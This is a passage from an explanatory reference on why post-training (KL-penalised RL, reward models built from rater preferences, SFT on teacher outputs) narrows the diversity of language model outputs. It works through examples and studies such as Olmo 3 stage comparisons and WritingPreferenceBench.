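where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the planet question with equal rewards and β = 0.1, Λ is about 1.042. The optimum is 71% Venus, 24% Mercury and 6% Mars, so the ratio is still 3:1. If Mercury earns 0.8, the ratio is about 21:1, almost the same as the 22:1 under reverse KL.

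The two penalties differ when β is smaller. At β = 0.01, the forward penalty gives a ratio of about 200:1, compared with more than a billion to one for the reverse penalty. Mercury keeps a share of 0.5%, which is an improvement, but a user would still have to ask about 200 times to expect to see it once. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, under a forward penalty, everything except the top-scoring strategy has a combined share of at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is the top strategy's starting probability and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. Here the limit is 3.5%. Probability still concentrates on the top strategy as β falls, but more slowly than under the reverse penalty.

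*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead keeps π* as the target and approximates the forward KL from π* to the model, arguing that methods based on reverse KL are prone to collapse. This changes nothing in the planet example if the model can match π* exactly, because both divergences are zero at 75% and 25%. The direction of the KL matters when the model does not match π*.

Dymetman thinks falling short is normal. A model can easily learn to produce one particular text, because it only has to make the right token likely at each step. To produce all the right texts in the correct proportions, it has to coordinate its choices wherever those texts diverge. Suppose the best mixture a model can achieve keeps Venus and Mercury at 3:1 but still says Mars 3% of the time. At β = 0.1, this mixture scores higher on the objective than always saying Venus (0.893 against 0.880). At β = 0.05, it scores lower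 (0.932 against 0.940), because avoiding the last few mistakes now adds more to the score than staying close to the starting model.

His toy experiment shows the same effect. The model writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and the nine sequences whose first and last symbols match are valid. The trained model sees only the previous symbol when it chooses the next, so it can't check the match directly. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of those three.

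A model of the same kind that minimised forward KL stayed much closer to the ideal distribution. But only 39% of the sequences it produced were valid, barely above the starting model's 35%, so most users would not consider it a successful alternative. Dymetman presents the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee.

### Why training can overshoot the optimum

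GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They used an ordinary KL penalty and tried a range of weights β for it. In all but one of the runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum alone doesn't predict this unless the starting model almost never said 2, and it can't explain any run that settled on 2.

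Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look instead at the path that training takes. They analyse a model with one freely adjustable logit for each answer and no KL penalty, and they assume gradient ascent in infinitely small steps with no sampling noise. An answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the average reward. Each logit then rises at the rate p × a, where p is the answer's current probability. Their theorem follows directly:

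d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

At the start of the planet example, the average reward is 0.4, so Venus and Mercury both have an advantage of 0.6. The logit for Venus rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the logit for Mercury at 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. Although the answers are equally good, the logit for Venus rises three times as fast because the model produces that answer three times as often.

Two quantities stay constant during training, so we can work out where this leads. The calculation below is this reference's own, based on the theorem. In it, z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the logits of Venus, Mercury and Mars.

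1. The sum z₁ + z₂ + z₃ stays constant, because advantages weighted by their probabilities always add up to zero.
2. The difference exp(−z₁) − exp(−z₂) also stays constant. If q is the probability of Mars, both right answers have an advantage of q, so z₁ rises at p₁q and z₂ at p₂q. Each p is exp(z) divided by the same total, S. Both exp(−z₁) and exp(−z₂) therefore fall at the rate q/S, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

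Starting with each logit equal to the logarithm of its probability, the sum is log 0.018 = −4.02 and the difference is 3.33 − 10 = −6.67. Requiring that 99% of answers be right supplies a third equation. The solution is z₁ = 1.24, z₂ = −1.94 and z₃ = −3.32, which gives about 95% Venus, 4% Mercury and 1% Mars. The same method gives the rest of the path:

| Right answers | Venus | Mercury | Mars | Venus to Mercury |
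|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3:1 |
| 60% | 47.8% | 12.2% | 40% | 3.9:1 |
| 80% | 68% | 12% | 20% | 5.7:1 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8:1 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24:1 |
| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 74:1 |

The probability of Mercury rises a little at first, as the model stops answering Mars, and then falls as the probability of Venus grows. By the time the model is 99% accurate, Mercury has dropped from 10% to 4%, even though it is a correct answer and the checker never scored Venus higher. The optimum with a KL penalty and equal rewards would have avoided this loss of good alternatives.

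These figures depend on how the mistakes are distributed. If the starting model had spread its 60% probability of a wrong answer evenly over six wrong answers, the ratio at 99% accuracy would be about 176 to 1, because training would take longer to suppress them all. If the right answers start with nearly equal probabilities, they stay fairly close. With one wrong answer and right answers starting at 21% and 19%, the model would reach 99% accuracy with the right answers at about 62% and 37%.

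Sinha and colleagues claim more than their theorem shows when they call collapse "inevitable" and say the ratio grows exponentially. Growth would be exponential only if the logarithm of the ratio rose at a constant rate. For two equally good answers, that rate is q(p₁ − p₂), which shrinks as mistakes become rarer. In the planet example, it falls from 0.12 at the start to 0.009 at 99% accuracy. Late in training, the ratio grows roughly with the square root of training time, so going from 24:1 to 74:1 takes about eight times as long as reaching 24:1 did. Mercury eventually disappears, but a developer would probably stop training well before then.

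The result also depends on the update rule, although Sinha and colleagues state in their abstract that collapse occurs whatever the optimisation algorithm. Natural-gradient methods measure the size of an update by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of its parameters. They raise each logit at the rate a, without the factor p. The logarithm of the ratio then changes at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ, which is zero for Venus and Mercury, so their ratio stays at 3:1. The abstract's statement that log-ratios evolve "linearly in their reward difference" fits this rule better than it fits the theorem. If Mercury's reward were 0.8, the ratio would grow exponentially under natural-gradient updates. With unequal rewards and no penalty, Sinha and colleagues are right that collapse is built into the objective, since only a model that always answers Venus gets the highest possible average reward.

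A KL penalty changes the conclusion again. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of such a penalty "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding a penalty changes the objective. The optimal ratio is then finite, at 75% to 25% for β = 0.1. If a developer added that penalty when the model had reached 95% and 4%, the ratio would start to fall.

It may fall very slowly, however, when β is small. Dymetman repeated his toy experiment with a model that could represent the ideal distribution, and the model still collapsed under exact gradient training when β was small. Early in training, the reward for avoiding mistakes was so strong that it drove the model towards a single sequence before the penalty had much effect. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

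The theorem leaves out some complications of real training, including shared weights and small samples, but the experiments suggest that training strongly favours common answers. In Sinha and colleagues' grid world, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals gave the same reward. If the agent had chosen evenly among the paths, it would have reached the second goal in 17% of attempts. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both goals early on, but ended up going to the one with more paths in nearly every attempt. Training may similarly favour a metaphor that a model can phrase in many ways.

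They also trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, with a KL penalty on puzzles whose valid solutions are all known. After GRPO, the model recovered 16% of the valid solutions to puzzles about cause and effect. After IPS-GRPO, which divides each reward by how common the answer was in its group, it recovered 44%.

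## What human raters and reward models favour

A reward model might score "Time is a river" only slightly above "Time is a thief", but training can turn that small difference in reward into a large difference in probability. The scores come from preference data, which can favour the usual answer because individual raters like familiar text. Disagreement among raters can also favour the usual answer, because training tends to give the answer preferred by the larger group a probability far above that group's share of raters.

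### Turning choices into scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each response, but raters only choose between pairs. Developers usually connect the two with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score, r, and that

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If 55% of raters choose the river over the thief, the difference has to be log(55/45), or 0.20, and if 75% do, it has to be log 3, or 1.10. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

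The formula does not account for why raters disagree. A 55/45 split could mean that every rater was nearly indifferent and more or less guessed, or that 55% love rivers and 45% are sick of them. The reward model learns a difference of 0.20 in both cases.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after a prompting method they propose, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

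r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_base(y) + ε

Here r_true is the response's real quality, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to a prompt. The middle term measures familiarity by how likely the base model was to write the response, which is a reasonable proxy because a base model learns to predict ordinary text. The weight α is positive if raters are biased toward familiar text and zero if they are not.

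The optimum under a KL penalty is proportional to π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β). With the biased reward, the familiarity term contributes a factor of exp((α/β) log π_base(y)), which is the same as π_base(y)^(α/β). The noise cancels, leaving

π*(y) ∝ π_base(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

With no bias, the exponent is 1, and two equally good answers keep the ratio they had in the starting model. Any positive α widens the ratio. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the ratio of Venus to Mercury goes from 3:1 to 9:1. Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to lowering the temperature, and describe the bias as a tiebreaker among responses of equal quality. Open-ended questions have many such responses, so the bias could explain why a model's good answers become more alike, which equal rewards could not.

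Zhang and colleagues first cite psychology research as evidence that people have this bias. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure (the mere-exposure effect), and to find text truer and better written when it is easy to process. They accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already expect. Zhang and colleagues also cite the availability heuristic, but it supports their claim less directly because it mainly concerns how people judge frequency. This research is about people in general, so it doesn't establish how paid raters behave when they compare two chatbot answers.

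So they looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness rating, the response that had the higher probability under a base model also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Going from one standard deviation less typical than the rival response to one standard deviation more typical raised a response's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

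They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets. Across five base models, the preferred response had the higher likelihood 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This second test is weaker because it didn't hold correctness fixed. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 made the choices instead of people, so human psychology can't directly explain the result there.

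Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so the effect of these α values depends on the answer's length. For a one-token answer, the two measures are the same. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and a ratio of 3:1 becomes about 1,570:1. For two answers of 100 tokens each, averaging divides the log-probability by 100, so the equivalent α is only 0.0057. The exponent is then 1.06, and 3:1 becomes 3.2:1. To bring the exponent back to 6.7, β would have to be as low as 0.001, which some developers use. The measured bias could therefore have a large effect on one-word answers at ordinary settings, while its effect on essays and stories depends heavily on how weak the penalty is.

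### Is likely text simply better text?

Ratings can correlate with likelihood even when raters are unbiased. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clear and the other is clumsy, repetitive or badly organised. Raters will find the clear one more helpful, and a base model will probably assign it a higher likelihood, because most published writing is reasonably clear. Part of the effect that Zhang and colleagues attribute to α may therefore be part of r_true.

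Length could also contribute. Text usually becomes easier for a model to predict as it goes on, so longer responses tend to have a higher average likelihood per token, and raters may like them for being thorough. The HelpSteer regression compared likelihoods without controlling for length.

The relationship between likelihood and ratings may not be linear either. Reviewing earlier work, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) note in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range, and that good human writing does not sit at the most predictable end. A fitted line could slope upwards simply because raters dislike garbled responses, which have very low likelihood. That would reveal little about how raters choose between two fluent answers. To show that typicality bias narrows the choice among good answers, researchers would have to measure it among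 good answers, preferably in creative writing.

Training produces the same model whether raters favour likely text out of bias or because it is better. The exponent is 1 + α/β in both cases, so the estimate supports the prediction that outputs become less varied, but it does not show whether the lost alternatives were any good.

If preference data favour predictable text, a model trained on them might also favour it when judging other models' writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in two open 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, following each from the base model through SFT and DPO. Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, then chose the better story in each of 200 pairs written by the other family. Training made the models' own stories more predictable. Measured with the other family's base model, they were less surprising per token than stories by their own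 base model, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. The models' judgements hardly changed. No trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out growth of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

This result is mildly surprising under the typicality account but doesn't refute it. No human raters took part, and DPO changes what a model writes, which may have little to do with how it answers a question about two stories. By contrast, according to Nik Khah and Bahreini, Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that model judges give higher scores than people do to text the judges can easily predict. If so, developers who replace human raters with models could strengthen whatever bias the raters had.

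### When raters disagree

Suppose raters have no bias towards familiar text and simply want different things. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the two responses. If 55% of raters choose coffee, a perfect reward model gives coffee a reward 0.20 higher than tea. If the model initially suggests each drink half the time, the optimally trained model is exp(0.20/β) times as likely to suggest coffee as tea. At β = 1, this reproduces the raters' 55/45 split. The model suggests coffee 88% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.05.

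| Raters who choose coffee | Coffee at β = 1 | Coffee at β = 0.1 | Coffee at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

With no penalty, the optimal model always answers "coffee", even if raters prefer it by only 51 to 49. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores the minority. The reward model records the raters' proportions exactly, but the optimisation exaggerates them. Disagreement among raters is common. In two RLHF projects that Xiao and colleagues cite, even trained labelers disagreed in more than a fifth of comparisons.

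The optimum also depends on the starting model. At β = 1, the odds after training are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the starting model says coffee 90% of the time, the optimum is 92% coffee. If it says coffee only 10% of the time, the optimum is 12%, even though most raters wanted coffee. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the optimum for that second model would be 45%. So RLHF doesn't always amplify the majority preference, and with a strong penalty it can preserve a habit from earlier training that most raters would vote against.

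Xiao and colleagues measured how strongly starting models favour one response over another by having Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small models from Meta, write two responses to each prompt. The starting models usually gave nearly all the relative probability to one of the two, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because each extra token lowers the probability of a response. This makes the result hard to interpret as evidence about opinions, since a short reply and a long one can express the same opinion and still have very different probabilities.

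They also tried replacing the KL penalty with a term meant to match the raters' proportions. This brought both models closer to those proportions, but their outputs had lower entropy than with ordinary RLHF in every reported setting. Giving minority views a fair share of the probability evidently doesn't necessarily make a model's outputs more diverse.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on the step before optimisation, when developers pool all the raters' choices. It shows that a single reward model fitted to pooled data learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplied. Suppose that 80% of raters pick coffee over tea nine times out of ten, and the other 20% pick tea nine times out of ten. Overall, coffee wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. After optimisation at β = 0.1, a model that started out saying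 coffee and tea equally often would say coffee more than 99.99% of the time, including to tea drinkers. If the groups were the same size, coffee would win exactly half the comparisons, and the reward model would score the two drinks equally, as if the raters had no preference.

One theorem sets a minimum on how poorly a single reward serves a group. This minimum rises as the group's tastes become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

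A small experiment with GPT-2 simulated a majority (80%) that preferred positive film reviews and a minority (20%) that preferred short ones. After ordinary RLHF, the model's reviews were very positive but did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity. The model could have satisfied both groups, since a review can be both short and positive and the majority didn't care about length.

A larger experiment used GPT-4 to play raters with different tastes and varied the sizes of two groups. The reward model's accuracy at predicting each group's choices changed as follows:

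| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the two groups supplied equal amounts of data, as in the first row of the table, one reward model predicted both groups' choices fairly well. It could not have done so if the groups had disagreed about everything, which complicates Chakraborty and colleagues' description of their theorem as an impossibility result. When one group supplied twice as much data as the other, accuracy fell by over 20 points for the minority and rose by 6 for the majority. Collecting balanced data would apparently have prevented much of the minority's loss, at least among these simulated raters.

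Pooling raters' votes probably favours metaphors that few people dislike. Suppose 70% of raters choose a river metaphor and 30% choose a sandwich metaphor. Each rater casts one vote, so the river gets the higher score even if the 70% found it merely acceptable and the 30% were delighted by the sandwich.

### How well reward models judge creative writing

Reward models are good at choosing between two responses when one contains an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, reports that they are 95% accurate on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises safety, facts and following instructions. The paper introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test how they perform when neither response has an obvious fault.

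The researchers collected stories, poems, advertisements and other texts from 20 language models and discarded about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A text that was complete and well structured but "predictable and lacking in originality" could score at most 2. The benchmark contains the 1,800 pairs (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

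| Type of judge | Number tested | Average accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| General language models asked to choose | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |
| Reward models that write out reasoning first | 3 | 64.6% | 81.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The first row covers the kind of reward model most common in RLHF, and the researchers conclude that such models mainly learn to detect errors rather than quality. The abstract's 81.8% for reasoning reward models is one model's score in English. Another model of the same type scored 50.3% in Chinese.

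There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. One of the four standard reward models, AceMath, specializes in mathematics, and its English scores match those of a much larger general model to the decimal in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The claim that standard reward models are indistinguishable from chance is true only of their average. The best of them scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, which is too high to be explained by luck with that many pairs. The large differences between genres probably reflect small samples, since scores on Chinese poetry range from 18.2% to 90% and most of those scores are multiples of one eleventh.

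The benchmark is also an indirect test of typicality bias, because its annotators marked predictable writing down. A reward model that strongly favoured predictable writing should score well below 50%. The averages are slightly above 50%, so the models' scores seem mostly unrelated to the annotators' preferences rather than opposed to them. Training on these scores could still reduce diversity, because it amplifies arbitrary differences in score just as much as meaningful ones.

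Newer reward models do better when developers train them to judge creative writing. *UniCreative* (2026) reports an agreement rate of 80.7% on creative writing for its own model, which compares two texts and explains its choice. On the same benchmark, the best models that only output a score reached about 78%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73.1%. Since models can do this well without explaining their choices, the near-random results on WritingPreferenceBench may be due more to training data than to a lack of written reasoning.

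Evaluators that judge pairs of model-written texts accurately may be less accurate when a pair includes human writing. In *StoryAlign* (2026), one automated evaluator reached 94% accuracy when both stories came from language models, but only 54% when a person had written one of them. WritingPreferenceBench contains only model-written text, so it can't be used to detect this weakness. Tests also differ in whose taste counts as correct. LitBench derives its human judgements from stories on Reddit, and *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 2,480 of its comparisons. Popularity with Reddit readers and trained annotators' scores are both defensible standards, but they will sometimes favour different stories.

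The wording of the question can also matter. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether small judge models could tell a story from the same words in random order. All of them could do so reliably when asked which of the two stories was "better". When asked which was "more creative", both base models still passed, but every trained judge failed, and Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. The trained judges may have associated creativity with any kind of strangeness, which would make "creative" a risky word in a scoring prompt.

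A more accurate judge may not train a better writing model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before choosing with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of creative texts, but they lost this advantage when researchers used them to train a writing model. The model's outputs converged in style under both kinds of judge. Another language model, rather than people, judged the final results, and it may have shared some of the preferences of the judges that answered at once.

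### When the familiar answer is the right one

Most people who ask for a cover letter or an explanation of inflation want clear, conventional prose. Familiar wording takes less effort to read, and readers can rely on it to mean what they expect. Metaphors also need to be understood. Readers grasp "time is a river" immediately, while "time is a sandwich" needs explaining. If raters prefer the first metaphor because it is easier to understand, they are judging the response correctly.

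There is also a sound argument for giving everyone the majority's choice. Suppose that 55% of users are happy only with coffee and 45% only with tea, and the model can't tell them apart. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 55% of users, while matching the raters' proportions, by suggesting coffee 55% of the time and tea 45%, satisfies 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. For users who want one answer and will ask only once, matching the proportions is therefore slightly worse than always suggesting the majority's choice.

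If users ask for more suggestions, matching the proportions works better than always suggesting coffee. After five suggestions, a model that matches them will have offered about 97% of users the drink they wanted, compared with only 55% for a model that always suggests coffee. The same applies to brainstorming and any other request where the user wants to look through several ideas before choosing.

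Raters compare only two responses at a time, so they almost never see how often a model repeats the same idea across many responses. A rater can sensibly prefer a metaphor that likens time to a river over one that likens it to a sandwich, without wanting four out of five metaphors about time to be rivers.

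## Where in training diversity is lost

In theory, both imitation and reward training can narrow a model's answers. Measuring how much each does so in practice requires comparing versions of the same model from different points in training. Some of the best-known evidence doesn't come from such comparisons, which is partly why people have blamed different stages for the narrowing.

### Early suspicion of RLHF

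In November 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus published "Mysteries of mode collapse" on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. It described how OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answer to questions that had many reasonable answers. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, whereas the base model spread its answers much more widely. janus attributed this to RLHF.

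OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with SFT, not RLHF, using demonstrations from people and model outputs that raters had given the top score. janus added a correction to the post. So one of the first well-known examples of mode collapse came from a model that had learned by imitation, partly from the output of other models.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained models with SFT and with RLHF, then tested both on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. The RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their responses to any one input were much less varied, and their responses across different inputs were somewhat less varied. This is good evidence that RLHF reduces diversity more than SFT does, but it doesn't show how much diversity SFT had already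 removed.

Later studies could answer that question because some developers began to publish the model versions saved after each stage of training. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Peeperkorn and colleagues used two earlier generations of OLMo to measure how much each stage reduced diversity in story writing, with 50 stories per prompt. Karouzos and colleagues report that the study found the steepest drop at DPO.

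### Three lines of training from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues did the same for Olmo 3 on a much wider range of tasks. The Allen Institute for AI trained three lines of models from the same 7-billion-parameter base model:

- **Think** reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million worked responses from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
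- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT data consisted of about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including three versions of GPT. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. There are six versions, with rewards for mathematics, code, following precise instructions, or a general mixture.

The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summarising news to writing stories. They scored only the Think models' final answers, not their reasoning. The first three rows of the table give their averages for diversity in meaning, measured by the distance between embeddings. The last three rows average their results for the four tasks closest to open-ended questions: general instructions (Alpaca), stories (WritingPrompts), contested topics (PRISM) and real user requests (WildBench).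 Each change is a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line and tasks | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Think, 4 open-ended | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39% |
| Instruct, 4 open-ended | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33% |
| RL-Zero, 4 open-ended | none | none | −10 | 90% |

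Imitating two teacher models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced the base model's diversity by 62%, while reinforcement learning alone reduced it by 7%. This fits how each method works. SFT trains the model to imitate text from another source, and that text probably isn't very varied if it comes from two models that have already been through post-training. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, so it has no outside text to copy.

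But reinforcement learning on its own also improved the model much less. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% right on its first attempt. The RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Judges preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected if the stories were no better. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its diversity, so RL-Zero's results don't show how much diversity a model would lose if it reached Think's level of skill by another route.

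One RL-Zero model, trained longer on code, did change a lot, going from solving at most 18% of the HumanEval programming problems to solving about 66%. Its programs as a whole stayed as varied as the base model's (0.44 against 0.41), but its correct programs were less varied (0.07 against 0.12). The second comparison is shaky because the base model wrote few correct programs. Still, it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning would still preserve diversity if it worked better. In the Instruct line, the RL stage reduced diversity on GSM8K by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's diversity.

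Karouzos and colleagues also argue that narrower rewards preserve less diversity. On average, the RL-Zero model with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of its diversity, while the one with rewards for code kept 88%. The instruction-following model's diversity roughly doubled on CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's output, which raised its average. Without CRUXEval, it kept about 93%, much the same as the model with mathematics rewards, and both still kept more than the code model.

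### How much depends on the training data

The Think line lost most of its diversity at SFT, while the Instruct line's loss was split more evenly between SFT and DPO. Since both lines used the same methods in the same order, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data matter as much as the method. They advise developers who care about diversity to collect demonstrations from several models rather than one or two.

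The two lines overlap, because the Allen Institute started Instruct's SFT from Think's SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own SFT then raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's, and DPO removed nearly all of that gain. The rise during the second round of SFT supports the advice about broader data.

On the four open-ended tasks, however, it raised average diversity only from 40% to 44% of the base model's. Stories became slightly more varied, while answers to WildBench's user requests became less varied. Most of the recovery, and most of the later loss at DPO, occurred on summaries, mathematics and other tasks with more constrained answers. On open-ended questions, the two lines look much alike, with SFT causing most of the loss of diversity in both.

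On the contested topics in PRISM, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its two teachers, which could not represent the full range of perspectives. That sounds plausible, though Instruct, which was trained on broader data, also lost 78%. Using more teachers might prevent this kind of loss, but Instruct's mixture was not enough.

Fortier and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended queries from Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Tülu 3 (8 and 70 billion) after each stage of training: SFT, DPO and RLVR. On most queries, the responses were already very similar after SFT, with an average similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only modestly. The queries with the most uniform responses after SFT were almost exactly the same as those with the most uniform responses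 after RLVR. Because the comparison doesn't include base models, it can't show how much diversity was lost during SFT.

The source of the SFT data might explain why Kirk and colleagues found such a large effect of RLHF. In their summarisation task, SFT used summaries written by Reddit users, which gave the model varied text to imitate. Olmo 3's SFT data came mostly from models that had already been through preference training or reinforcement learning, so SFT could pass on their narrowness in one step. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. To do so, a developer would have to train the same base model on demonstrations from one, two and ten teachers, keeping the number of examples constant.

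Think and Instruct differ in more than the number of teachers. Think's data included long reasoning while Instruct's did not, and the two rounds of SFT started from different models, so the study only partly separates the effects of data from those of method. Reasoning at the time of answering is unlikely to be the cause of Think's lower diversity, since turning it off did not restore diversity on most tasks.

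All 13 models had 7 billion parameters, and all responses were sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Raising the temperature to 1.0 for the base model, with a slightly different sampling rule, increased its average diversity from 0.32 to 0.37, a small change compared with the fall to about 0.12. The researchers didn't test the other models at 1.0, so the gap could be larger or smaller at other temperatures.

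### Mistakes removed and alternatives lost

Some of the lost diversity consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on tasks with checkable answers both among all 16 responses and among only the correct ones.

They report that only 38% of the fall in diversity on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, remained when only correct responses were counted, but this doesn't match their detailed results. The table below gives those results for the base model and the finished Instruct model. Its last column divides the fall among correct responses by the fall among all responses.

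| Task | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

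The same calculation gives 65% on MBPP for the finished Think model. Since 38% and 62% add up to 100%, the researchers may have reported the share that came from removing mistakes instead of the share that remained. If the table is right, most of the narrowing on MBPP affected correct programs, and HumanEval is the only one of these tasks where removing mistakes explains nearly all of the fall. A separate comparison of program structure supports this. The structural diversity of correct solutions fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct on MBPP, but stayed at 0.59 on HumanEval.

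These percentages are rough. The base model got only about 19% of its MBPP attempts right, so its correct programs come disproportionately from the easier problems, while a better model solves more of the harder ones. Some of the difference in diversity may therefore be due to the problems rather than the models.

Correct answers that are all alike can also limit what a user gains from asking several times. One common technique is to sample 16 answers and take the most frequent. On GSM8K, this raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had less to gain because it was already right 93% of the time, but its later attempts also added little information to the first. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the same technique made most of the models less accurate. If a model usually repeats a misconception, taking its most frequent answer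 makes it do so more reliably.

Stories can't be automatically checked for correctness, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge. The finished models' stories beat the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons, but they were 63% less diverse, and the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Most of the improvement came from SFT, after which Instruct already won 93.1% of comparisons and kept 51% of the base model's diversity. DPO and RLVR raised the win rate by another four percentage points and reduced diversity to 37% of the base model's.

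Some of the lost variety was worthless. The base model's stories scored very low for variety of wording, which suggests that they often repeated phrases or got stuck in loops.

### Similarity between finished models

Other well-known studies cover only finished models. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended queries that people had put to a chatbot. They selected 100 and sampled 50 responses per query from each of more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a query exceeded 0.8. Random pairs of responses to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

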